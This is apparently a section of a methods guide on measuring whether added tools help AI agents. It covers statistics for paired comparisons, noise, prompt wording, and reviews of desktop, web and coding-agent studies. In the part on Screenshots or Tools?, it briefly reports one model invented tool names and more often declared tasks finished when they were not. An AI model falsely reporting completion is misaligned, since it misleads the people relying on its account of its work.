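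Comparing only tasks in which the agent called the tool still has a weakness. The agent may call the tool in one run of a task and not in the next, and it may be more likely to call when its reasoning has already gone wrong. One solution is to branch both runs from the same recorded state. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) lists this among the ways to pair runs, and Zhang, Chundur and colleagues did it in their replay of geochemistry runs. Here the runs would branch at the agent's first call, and one would get the tool's result while the other got a message that the tool is unavailable. As with a no-op tool, the wording of that message could affect the answer, so the evaluator should try more than one wording.

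## When is a difference between two modes more than noise?

An agent that runs the same tasks twice under the same conditions will usually get two different scores. A higher score with the tool therefore means little until the evaluator knows how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### Where the variation comes from

The first source of noise is the choice of tasks. A benchmark of 200 questions is a sample of all the questions the agent might get, and another 200 would give a somewhat different gain.

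The second source of noise is the model, which picks each token partly at random. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, didn't help. In one case, two runs at temperature zero wrote the same first 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole folder. Only the run that searched the folder fixed the bug.

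The environment changes too. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the agent versions and model names, but they point out that a provider can change the build, load or routing behind a hosted model at any time. Alternating runs of the two modes, instead of finishing one mode first, spreads such changes over both.

Their study also shows that a few runs can rank pairings of agent and model wrongly. Agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Each of six pairings did this task 52 times. Among runs that followed the data rules, the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, while the averages of all six pairings lay within 0.0095 of each other. When the researchers compared two pairings that used the same model, taking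 three runs from each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws.

Those percentages come from a single task. On a benchmark with many tasks, much of the randomness averages out, and Bjarnason and colleagues' standard deviations were only 0.7 to 1.8 points. Noise also depends on the model. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8, so an evaluator can't use one model's noise estimate for another.

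The fourth source is the wording of the prompt, which repeated runs of one prompt can't reveal.

### Comparing the modes task by task

Suppose the warehouse team gives its agent a tool that searches delivery records and runs 200 new questions once in each mode, with these invented results:

| | Solved without the tool | Not solved without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with the tool | 88 | 24 |
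| Not solved with the tool | 12 | 76 |

The agent solves 112 questions with the tool (56%) and 100 without it (50%), a gain of 6 points. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true value. There are two ways to calculate it:

> Unpaired: √(0.56 × 0.44 / 200 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 200) = 5.0 points
>
> Paired: √((0.12 + 0.06 − 0.06²) / 200) = 3.0 points

The unpaired formula treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. The paired formula uses the difference on each question, which is +1 for the 24 gains (12%), −1 for the 12 losses (6%) and 0 for the other 164. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, is −3.8 to 15.8 points unpaired and 0.2 to 11.8 paired. The unpaired result is compatible with the tool doing moderate harm, while the paired result suggests a benefit, though possibly a tiny one.

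Pairing helps because many of the same questions are easy or hard in both modes, and this shared difficulty cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement "free", since it needs no extra runs. But pairing requires records that link each task's results across modes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models should hand work to tools, couldn't run paired tests because its records didn't link results across conditions.

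With so few changed questions, an exact test is a useful check on the interval. If the tool makes no difference on average, each of the 36 changed questions is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction, is:

> p = 2 × (chance of 12 or fewer heads in 36 tosses) = 0.065

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a one-sided version to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. A one-sided test would give p = 0.033 for the warehouse result. But a tool can hurt performance as well as help it, so the team should use the two-sided test unless it committed to one direction beforehand.

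The paired interval just excludes zero, and the exact test just misses the usual 5% threshold. They disagree because the interval uses a smooth approximation, while the exact test counts whole questions. If the agent had solved one of its 12 lost questions with the tool, the exact p-value would have been 0.041. There is moderate evidence that the tool helps, and one question is too little to decide between "works" and "doesn't work".

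The team could have predicted this with Miller's planning formula. If 18% of questions change outcome between the two modes, a test with 200 questions has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 8 points. Having the same chance of detecting a 6-point effect takes about 390 questions.

### More runs or more tasks

Repeated runs reduce only some of the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions:

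> total variance = data variance + prediction variance

If two models each answer a given question the same way every time, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52, repeating the test would always give the same 2-point gap. But another 100 questions might easily reverse it. The spread between runs is zero, so using it as the error bar would make the gap look certain when it is only weak evidence that one model is better.

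Averaging over runs is still worthwhile, because Wang finds that prediction noise usually makes up most of the noise in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to 2 to 4.

Running each question more times makes smaller differences reliably detectable, but only up to a limit. In an example with 198 questions, Miller's formula puts the smallest reliably detectable difference at 13.2 points with one run per question, 7.5 with ten, and about 6.6 with unlimited runs. Detecting a smaller difference than that would require more questions.

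Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These numbers account only for prediction noise, so they apply to the same 500 bugs and not to bugs in general. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's 52 runs per pairing measured performance on one year's flights very precisely. But when they scored the agents' programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained, and the spread between the six pairings' averages shrank from 0.0095 to 0.0021.

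Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for more runs. Miller advises against it because it can change the agent's behavior and can turn variation between runs of the same question into variation between questions, which averaging repeated runs can't remove. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the score of the coding model DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness when the temperature went from 1 to 0, and its runs varied just as much.

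With five runs of the same 200 questions, the safe procedure is to average each question's runs within each mode and then compare the modes across the 200 questions. Treating the runs as 1,000 independent questions would shrink the warehouse team's standard error to 1.3 points, which is right only if the tool helps equally on every question. The two modes don't need equal numbers of runs, but a report should explain unequal numbers, such as those in Anthropic's think-tool test on SWE-bench.

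*Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of email agents, averaged three runs per task and then used a bootstrap, which redraws the tasks at random 10,000 times to see how much the average difference varies. One check in *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of memory in coding agents, applies the exact test to the majority result of three runs. Majority voting keeps the test simple but counts two successes out of three the same as three.

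Related tasks cause the same problem as repeated runs. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss every question on it. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. For coding agents, the natural way to group tasks is by repository. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) averaged the paired differences within each repository and then tested whether more repositories had improved than worsened.

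Some chance events affect a whole run at once. Jarmak cites a 2018 experiment by Reimers and Gurevych that compared one score from each of two identical systems and found "significant" differences in up to 26% of comparisons, when a 5% threshold should give about 5%. The usual formulas assume that chance acts on each question separately, which Wang notes is true of sampled answers but not of a training seed. For an agent, a provider's update between two runs would similarly affect the whole second run. Repeating the full run of each mode several times, on different days, would expose such an effect, which a single run per mode can't do however many tasks it contains.

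### Many tests

A team that tests 20 useless tools at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to work, if the tests are independent. Holm's correction controls this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *From Evidence to Effect* (2026) reports nine comparisons between a software layer for agents and its alternatives. All nine favored the layer, which is encouraging, but none is convincing alone. In the clearest comparison, all six outcomes that changed favored the layer, giving p = 0.031, which rose to 0.281 after correction for nine tests.

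*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) prefers the Benjamini–Hochberg method to the simpler Bonferroni correction. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, while Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. The paper argues against Bonferroni partly on the mistaken grounds that it assumes independent tests. Bonferroni is valid for overlapping tests, but stricter than necessary. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for promising tools better than a final decision about one. Naming one main comparison in advance, as Bellam did for code-search tools, avoids much of the multiple-testing problem.

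### Showing that a tool makes no real difference

A team that wants to drop a tool may want to show that nothing would be lost. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show this, because a small enough test will miss almost any difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None of the researchers making these claims had stated in advance how large a difference they would count as negligible.

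An equivalence test starts with that number, called the margin. The evaluator runs two one-sided tests, which amounts to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. For the search tool, the interval is 1.1 to 10.9 points, so the tool isn't equivalent to no tool within ±5 points. Even a perfect tie, with 18 gains and 18 losses, would give −4.9 to +4.9 and barely pass. Singh's formula gives the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero:

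> tasks = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of tasks that change / margin²
>
> = 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.05² = 446

A margin of ±2 points would require nearly 2,800 tasks.

The choice of margin matters as much as the test, and the margin should be the smallest difference that would change the decision. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzles. For four models, McNemar's test detected a difference between the languages, but the paper calls the versions practically equivalent because each difference was at most 4.8 points, within a ±10-point margin. A developer deciding whether to pay for a tool would hardly consider 4.8 points negligible.

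Singh also recommends publishing how many answers changed. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models, the number of changed answers was typically about five times the net difference in correct answers. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where both models had the same score, they got different questions right. Kübler and colleagues point out that answers often change even when the model doesn't, which is why we recommended repeating the baseline run earlier.

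### How far does rewording move an agent?

The same instructions can be worded in many ways, and a test with a single prompt samples only one of them. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* gives the most direct evidence of how much wording matters for agents. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran six open models on the same questions in five wordings, with and without tools, and measured how much the gap between each pair of models changed with the wording.

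On questions about molecules, the median movement was 17 points with tools, but 2 points when the researchers printed the tool's report in the prompt so that no model had to call the tool. With tools, 4 of the 15 pairs of models switched order by a clear margin depending on the wording, while no pairs did without tools.

The wording mainly affected whether a model called the tool. Models were right 97% to 100% of the time when they called it, so their accuracy followed their call rate. Qwen3-8B's call rate varied by 43 points across the wordings, so its measured gain from the tool would vary too. With the models' own tool-calling format, all three tested called the tool every time for molecules, but Qwen3-8B's call rate in mathematics still ranged from 24% to 84%.

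Rewording a prompt can change other agent behavior even more. In a small test in *Read and Ignore* (2026), agents received no specific task. In one scenario, Qwen agents stated a need for instructions in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. These rates are rough because there were only ten runs per prompt. Some behavior, such as using all the available turns, appeared under every wording.

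Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that researchers have exaggerated prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and blame rigid scoring, which marks correct answers wrong when their format changes. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

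The tool study partly confirms this. On graph problems, reading each model's answer from a dedicated line, instead of from the probabilities of its first token, cut the median shift between wordings from 25 points to 5. But Hua and colleagues tested models without tools. Better scoring can help by recovering correct answers given in an odd format, so it can't help with a question on which the agent never called the tool it needed. Even when people judged a sample of the answers from Hua and colleagues' study, they reached the same verdict under all 12 templates for only 73% of questions.

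### Treating the wording as a sample

The remedy is to write several paraphrases of the shared prompt and run each one in both modes. The last column is the one to report. In this invented example, the first row is the search-tool test from above:

| Wording | Without the tool | With the tool | Tool effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 56% | +6 |
| Paraphrase 1 | 44% | 53% | +9 |
| Paraphrase 2 | 53% | 55% | +2 |
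| Paraphrase 3 | 47% | 54% | +7 |
| Paraphrase 4 | 51% | 52% | +1 |

The tool adds 5 points on average, and this effect has a standard deviation of 3.4 points across wordings. The spread of the scores can't replace that standard deviation, because if every paraphrase had raised or lowered both modes' scores equally, the scores would have varied while the tool's effect stayed the same.

The model's randomness could produce much of the 3.4-point spread even without the changes in wording, because each row rests on one run per mode. The team could check this by running the original wording five times in each mode. If the tool effect varied nearly as much across those runs, the paraphrases would have added little. The same check would also be useful for Bellam's comparison, which moved by 7 points between three prompts.

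A paraphrase has to preserve the instructions. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that adding a few instructions to a benchmark's system prompt produced gains that rivaled or exceeded those from further training, but the new prompt contained new advice, so it was not a paraphrase. Teams can also have a model do the rewriting, so that nobody polishes one mode's prompt more than the other's. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) used GPT-5-nano to rewrite the system prompts and tool descriptions for both of the tool-calling methods it compared. It used only one rewrite of each, which can reveal a fragile result but can't measure how much results vary with wording.

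Testing a tool also requires changing the usual summary of robustness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's accuracy on paraphrased prompts by its accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. The cap hides cases where the paraphrases raise accuracy, which matters because a rewording that helps only the baseline shrinks the tool's gain. A report on a tool should give the tool's signed effect under each wording, next to the invocation rate.

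The standard deviation is a better summary than the range, because the range can only grow as a team adds wordings. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski went from five wordings to ten, the range on molecule questions with tools grew by a median factor of 2.88. They warn that testing five wordings gives little information about new ones, so a gain that holds under all five could still disappear under a sixth.

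## What have comparisons of agent modes on the same tasks found?

Researchers have compared agents with and without added tools on desktop software, websites and code. In the comparisons that ran both modes in one harness over a whole benchmark, scores with the added tools ranged from 19.6 percentage points higher to 5.9 points lower. The task text usually stayed the same, but the tool definitions and sometimes the system prompt differed.

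### Screen control and direct tools

An agent that operates a computer can look at screenshots and click and type as a person would, or it can call functions that act on an application directly. In the studies below, these functions mostly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten open-source applications, with the same harness and a 300-second limit per attempt. The agent solved 142 tasks (70.6%) with screen control, 107 (53.2%) with MCP tools and 151 (75.1%) with both.

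The mode names are misleading. The "GUI-only" agent also had a command line and a file editor. The "MCP-only" agent apparently had them too, because its 53.2% reappears in the appendix as the score with the command line switched on. The MCP-only agent also had a shorter system prompt, without the advice on using the screen. The comparison between the GUI-only mode and the mode with both GUI and MCP tools is better controlled. Both modes use the default system prompt, which never mentions MCP, so the MCP tools and their definitions should be the only difference.

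That difference amounts to nine tasks. The researchers attempted each task three times per mode, but all the published rates, even those split by difficulty, correspond to whole numbers of tasks. Averages over three attempts would rarely do that, so the rates probably rest on one result per task. The totals show only the net change. If the MCP tools turned nine failures into successes and no successes into failures, an exact test gives p = 0.004. If they turned 20 failures into successes and 11 successes into failures, it gives about 0.15.

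The time limit may also explain part of the gain. Of the 59 failures with screen control alone, 11 were timeouts, compared with one timeout when the agent had both kinds of tool. A longer limit might have let the slower agent finish some of those 11 tasks.

The researchers then repeated the test without the command line and editor, which gives a two-by-two design:

| | Screen control | Screen control and MCP | Change |
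|---|---|---|---|
| With command line and editor | 70.6% | 75.1% | +4.5 |
| Without them | 67.0% | 65.5% | −1.5 |

The MCP tools helped only when the agent also had a command line. Their effect was 6 points higher with the command line than without it. Most of that difference comes from the 45 hardest tasks, where adding MCP led to seven more successes with the command line and two fewer without it. These are small numbers, but a team that tested the MCP tools in only one setup could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

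*OSWorld-MCP* covers more models and tasks. It tested six models and one multi-model agent, Agent-S2.5, on 361 desktop tasks, with and without 158 MCP tools, and averaged the results of three runs. The six models shared one agent configuration. Human reviewers had judged that at least one tool would make 250 of the tasks much more efficient, and that no tool would do so for the other 111. The table gives the results with a limit of 50 steps.

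| Agent | Screen control (%) | With MCP tools (%) | Change on the 250 tool tasks | Change on the other 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 27.2 | +18.0 | +4.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8 | 25.2 | +18.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8 | 39.1 | +5.1 | +5.8 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0 | 38.4 | +4.9 | +3.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.3 | +4.2 | +1.4 |
| Agent-S2.5 | 47.1 | 49.5 | +2.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9 | 14.8 | −0.6 | +3.9 |

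The last two columns work as a rough control. For o3, the whole gain came from tasks where reviewers expected a tool to help, which is good evidence that the tools caused it. Qwen3-VL gained slightly more on tasks where reviewers didn't expect a tool to help. The paper suggests that tools could make a task easier even when they save no steps, but the added text or chance could also explain this gain.

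The text can have a large effect even when the tools stay the same. In a test with a 15-step limit, shuffling the tool descriptions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the 111 tasks from 9.9% to 18.0%, a bigger change than any in the last column.

Unlike the time limit in MCPWorld, the step limit doesn't seem to explain the large gains here. The tools added 12.1 points to o3's score with 15 steps and 12.4 with 50. But the choice of tools may have inflated the gains. The researchers made some of the tools by having o3 write code to solve the benchmark's own tasks, then converting 72 working solutions. Reviewers removed any tools that looked too specific to one task, but tools that began as solutions to benchmark tasks will probably still help less on other work.

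### How often did the agents use the tools?

*OSWorld-MCP* reports a "tool invocation rate" of 36.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet, the highest of the six models, and concludes that models underuse tools. But the rate is the share of tasks that the agent solved in the expected way, with a tool if the reviewers thought one useful and without a tool otherwise. A failed task lowers the rate even if the agent called tools, so the rate isn't the share of runs with a tool call, and it can't exceed the accuracy, which was 43.3% here.

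Claude solved 42.4% of the 250 tool tasks and used a tool in about five out of six of those successes (35.3% of all the tool tasks). *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted tool calls on a slightly smaller set of the same tasks. Claude averaged 4.3 calls on tool tasks it solved and 5.4 on those it failed. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 0.01 and 0.00, so some models almost never call tools.

In *Screenshots or Tools?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cite the 36.3% as if it were the share of tasks with a call, but they also measured that share directly. They ran the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on the 309 *OSWorld-MCP* tasks that need no internet access. Only the Thinking version writes out its reasoning before acting. Both used the same harness, prompt template and tools. Each mouse click was already a tool call in the baseline, so adding MCP tools didn't introduce a new output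 format. The scores are averages over five runs.

| | Thinking | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Screen control | 30.5% | 25.4% |
| Screen control and MCP tools | 34.5% | 19.5% |
| Change | +4.0 | −5.9 |
| Tasks with an MCP call | 17.8% | 10.4% |

Both changes are more than twice their standard error. Fan and colleagues link the opposite signs to how the models handle tools. The Instruct version ignored the spreadsheet tools, invented tool names and more often declared a task finished when it wasn't. Fan and colleagues don't claim that reasoning causes the difference, because the two versions also differ in other ways.

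Scores for individual applications suggest that most of the Instruct version's loss is a presence effect, similar to those Paturi and colleagues found on general-knowledge questions. About 4.5 of the 5.9 lost points come from applications where it never called an MCP tool. In the image editor GIMP, its score fell from 57.7% to 34.6%, and bad tool calls can't have caused that because GIMP had no MCP tools. The researchers attribute changes of this kind to the altered prompt and random variation. They leave these applications out when they count where tools helped or hurt, but the headline figures include them. For the Thinking version, about 1.8 of the 4.0 points gained also come from applications where it made no MCP calls.

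Getting a model to call tools more often didn't help either. Fan and colleagues trained the Thinking version with a small reward for tool calls, and the share of spreadsheet tasks on which it used a tool rose from 3% to 33%, but its accuracy on tasks held out from training didn't improve. Adding tool documentation to the prompt tripled the calls it was meant to encourage but didn't change accuracy. The calls almost always ran without an error, but many had no useful effect. None of 23 find-and-replace calls that used search patterns did what the task needed, and neither did any of 16 file conversions. An agent that rarely calls tools therefore isn't necessarily missing easy gains.

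### Training an agent to choose between clicks and tools

Hu and colleagues trained ToolCUA, a model based on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, to decide when to click and when to call a tool. They rewarded it for solving tasks, using tools only where they help, and taking fewer steps. They then tested it on the same 107 Windows tasks with and without MCP tools, averaging three runs.

| Model | Screen control (%) | With MCP tools (%) | Tool calls per solved task |
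|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 28.0 | 26.8 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 34.4 | 33.1 | 0.05 |
| ToolCUA-8B | 37.7 | 40.5 | 1.74 |

ToolCUA's gain of 2.8 points is about three tasks per run, and the other two models' losses are smaller. All three differences could be noise. The table shows that only ToolCUA, the trained model, used the tools to any extent, so the other two models' losses can't come from relying on bad tool results in the tasks they solved.

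On 333 *OSWorld-MCP* tasks, the tools raised ToolCUA's score from 42.9% to 46.8%. This test has more tasks but is less independent of the agent's training. Of the 339 tasks in the last stage of training, 141 came directly from OSWorld, the benchmark that *OSWorld-MCP* extends, and another 124 were rewritten or expanded versions of existing tasks. The agent practiced these tasks with the tools available, so it may have learned to solve some of the test tasks with those tools.

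Training with tools doesn't seem to have made the agent worse at working without them, which would have lowered the baseline and inflated the gain. Another copy of the model, trained with screen control only on a similar amount of initial data, scored 42.05%, slightly less than ToolCUA without tools.

### Web agents and the source of the tools

Earlier studies of web agents disagreed about whether tools help weak or strong models more, but each used its own tools and models. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, ran the same five models in three existing agent frameworks, each with and without its tools. Hybrid-Agent has an average of 437 human-written functions per website, SkillWeaver has 88 programs per site written by GPT-4o, and WALT has eight tools per site written by GPT-5-mini. The table shows success rates without and with tools on WebArena, a set of tasks on working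 copies of sites such as a shop and a forum.

| Model | WALT (%) | SkillWeaver (%) | Hybrid-Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 | 36.5 → 49.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 | 19.3 → 38.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 | 10.1 → 22.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.5 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 30.4 | 26.2 → 42.7 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 35.3 → 40.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 | 16.6 → 31.2 |

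The functions written by people raised every model's score by 12.4 to 19.6 points. The tools written by models changed scores by −2.4 to +4.9 points. A 2-point difference is about 15 tasks, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

Every model scored lower in Hybrid-Agent with tools than in WALT without them. Without tools, GPT-5's score varied by 16.4 points between frameworks, which is more than any tool set added to its score. Part of Hybrid-Agent's large gain may therefore come from a weak baseline. Hybrid-Agent doesn't show the model screenshots by default. Adding them reduced the tools' contribution to GPT-5's score from 10.9 to 6.0 points on the shop's administration site and from 18.8 to 16.0 on the forum, so the tools had partly been making up for missing information.

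Lou and colleagues conclude that tools written by a model reliably help only a clearly weaker model. They tested this on one website each for the SkillWeaver and WALT frameworks, changing which model wrote the tools (GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini or GPT-5) while keeping the framework and the model using the tools fixed. GPT-5-nano improved with all six sets of tools. On WALT's forum tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 47.4% to 37.7% with GPT-4o's tools and to 39.5% with GPT-5-mini's, but rose slightly to 48.2% with its own. This comparison is better evidence than the main table, where the frameworks also differ in the number of tools and in what the agent sees. But it covers only two websites, and each new writer changes the tools' names and descriptions along with their code.

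Another experiment separated the information in a tool from the ability to run it. The researchers rewrote SkillWeaver's programs as plain-language instructions that the agent could read but not run. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the tools or with neither. It could ignore any advice that didn't fit, which isn't possible with a fixed program. For GPT-5, the tools contained useful knowledge, and making them executable seems to have been the problem. The instructions didn't give GPT-5-nano the same advantage, and the paper suggests that weaker models may do better with tools they can run.

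Tools generally increased token use in all three frameworks. Hybrid-Agent's tools improved accuracy most, but they also added the most tokens because its function list is long. Only WALT needed fewer steps with tools. Hybrid-Agent needed more, partly because the agent had to search for functions and read about them.

### Replacing a coding agent's tools

Coding agents can usually do the same job with several tools. For example, they can edit a file with a dedicated editor, a shell command or a short program. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested three modes in both Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The baseline mode had the product's usual tools. The second had the command line and read-only file tools, and the third had a single tool that runs Python or shell code and keeps its state between calls.

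The researchers took unusual care with the environment. They gave each run fresh settings and a clean copy of the project, removed the version history so that the agent couldn't look up the real fix, and added the grading tests only after the agent had finished. One set of tasks involved computing a result, and the other was 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench. The table compares the cost of the single-tool mode with that of the cheaper of the two alternatives. The costs are based on the full price for every token and adjusted for differences in whether the provider had already stored the start of the prompt.

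| Tasks | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | −24.6% (significant) | −6.7% (not significant) |
| SWE-bench bug fixes | +14.4% (not significant) | −19.9% (significant) |

The prompts were not quite fixed for Codex, although the paper describes them that way. Codex has no setting that turns off its file-patching tool, so the researchers added an instruction at the start of the prompt to enforce the restriction. The agent made a forbidden patch call in under 1% of cases, but the instruction may still have affected how it worked in other ways. Codex's 19.9% saving therefore reflects both the single tool and the instruction. The researchers could block Claude Code's other tools directly, so its 24.6% saving on computation is easier to attribute to the change of tools.

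Yang and colleagues attribute Codex's saving to how it grouped its work. With the single tool, it made about 2.5 tool calls per request to the model, versus about one in the baseline, and it could limit how much output each call returned. Claude had to write a script for every file edit, so tasks with more editing needed more output. Most of its extra cost on SWE-bench came from tasks that some runs failed, and the extra cost nearly disappeared on tasks that every run solved.

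Pass rates differed by less than three points between modes, and none of the four main comparisons was significant. Most tasks had the same outcome in all nine trials, which is stronger evidence that the modes solve about the same number of tasks. For these agents, the choice of tools mainly affected cost.

That also helps to reconcile two older results that seem to conflict. In 2024, SWE-agent solved 10.7 percentage points more of the SWE-bench tasks with specialized file tools than with a plain shell. Later, mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines with only a shell, solved more than 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model had changed as well as the tools, so the second result doesn't refute the first.

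### Published scores as a baseline

Using someone else's published score as the baseline saves half the runs, but it can reverse the result. *OSWorld-MCP* and Hu and colleagues both report what MCP tools do for Claude 4 Sonnet:

| Study | Screen control | With MCP tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld-MCP*, 361 tasks | 40.1% | 43.3% | +3.2 |
| *ToolCUA*, 333 tasks | 47.7% | 43.5% | −4.2 |

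The scores with tools are almost the same. The baselines differ because *OSWorld-MCP* ran both modes in one harness, while Hu and colleagues took the screen-control results from runs that OSWorld had released.

The difference in task count can't explain the gap. The 333 tasks exclude impossible tasks. The 40.1% baseline in *OSWorld-MCP* is about 145 of 361 tasks. Even if all 145 were among the 333, the baseline would rise only to 43.5%, well below 47.7%. Something else about the released runs, probably the harness or the prompts, must have produced the higher score.

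Relying on baseline scores borrowed from other work weakens Hu and colleagues' broader finding that simply adding tools confuses existing agents. The three models with borrowed baselines lost 4.2, 12.1 and 13.5 points, while the two existing models that Hu and colleagues ran themselves in both modes lost only 0.8 and 3.0. Tools may still have hurt these agents, but the largest losses come from the comparisons with borrowed baselines, which are less reliable.

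The same caution applies when developers publish their own models' scores with and without tools, because the two scores may come from different prompts or token limits.

### Where the settings agree and conflict

In all three settings, tools improved accuracy most when they let the agent do something it couldn't otherwise do reliably. On the desktop, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro controlled the screen poorly and gained about 18 points on tasks suited to tools. On the web, the largest gains came from functions that covered most of what each site could do. The coding agents could already do their work in several ways, and changing their tools barely affected how much they solved. *SkillsBench*, where all 18 configurations improved, fits this pattern, since skills written by people can supply knowledge the agent lacks.

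Weaker models gained more than stronger ones in some settings but not in others. They usually did with web tools written by other models. On the desktop, the weaker of the two Qwen3-VL-8B versions lost points while the stronger one gained. Qwen2.5-VL started with almost the same score as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but gained only 0.9 points. A low baseline leaves more room to improve, but the model also has to recognize when a tool applies and call it correctly.

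The results on efficiency conflict as well. Six of the seven agents in *OSWorld-MCP* needed fewer steps with MCP tools at the 50-step limit, whereas web agents generally used more tokens, and coding agents became cheaper or more expensive depending on the product and the task. A tool can reduce steps while increasing tokens, because one call may replace several clicks but the tool's definition makes every prompt longer. The number of tools probably explains some of the conflict, since Hybrid-Agent added hundreds of functions while the coding study replaced a whole set of tools with one. Long tool lists can also reduce accuracy. *OSWorld-MCP* normally shows the agent only the tools for the application in use, and listing all 158 instead lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at the 15-step limit from 20.5% to 15.5%.
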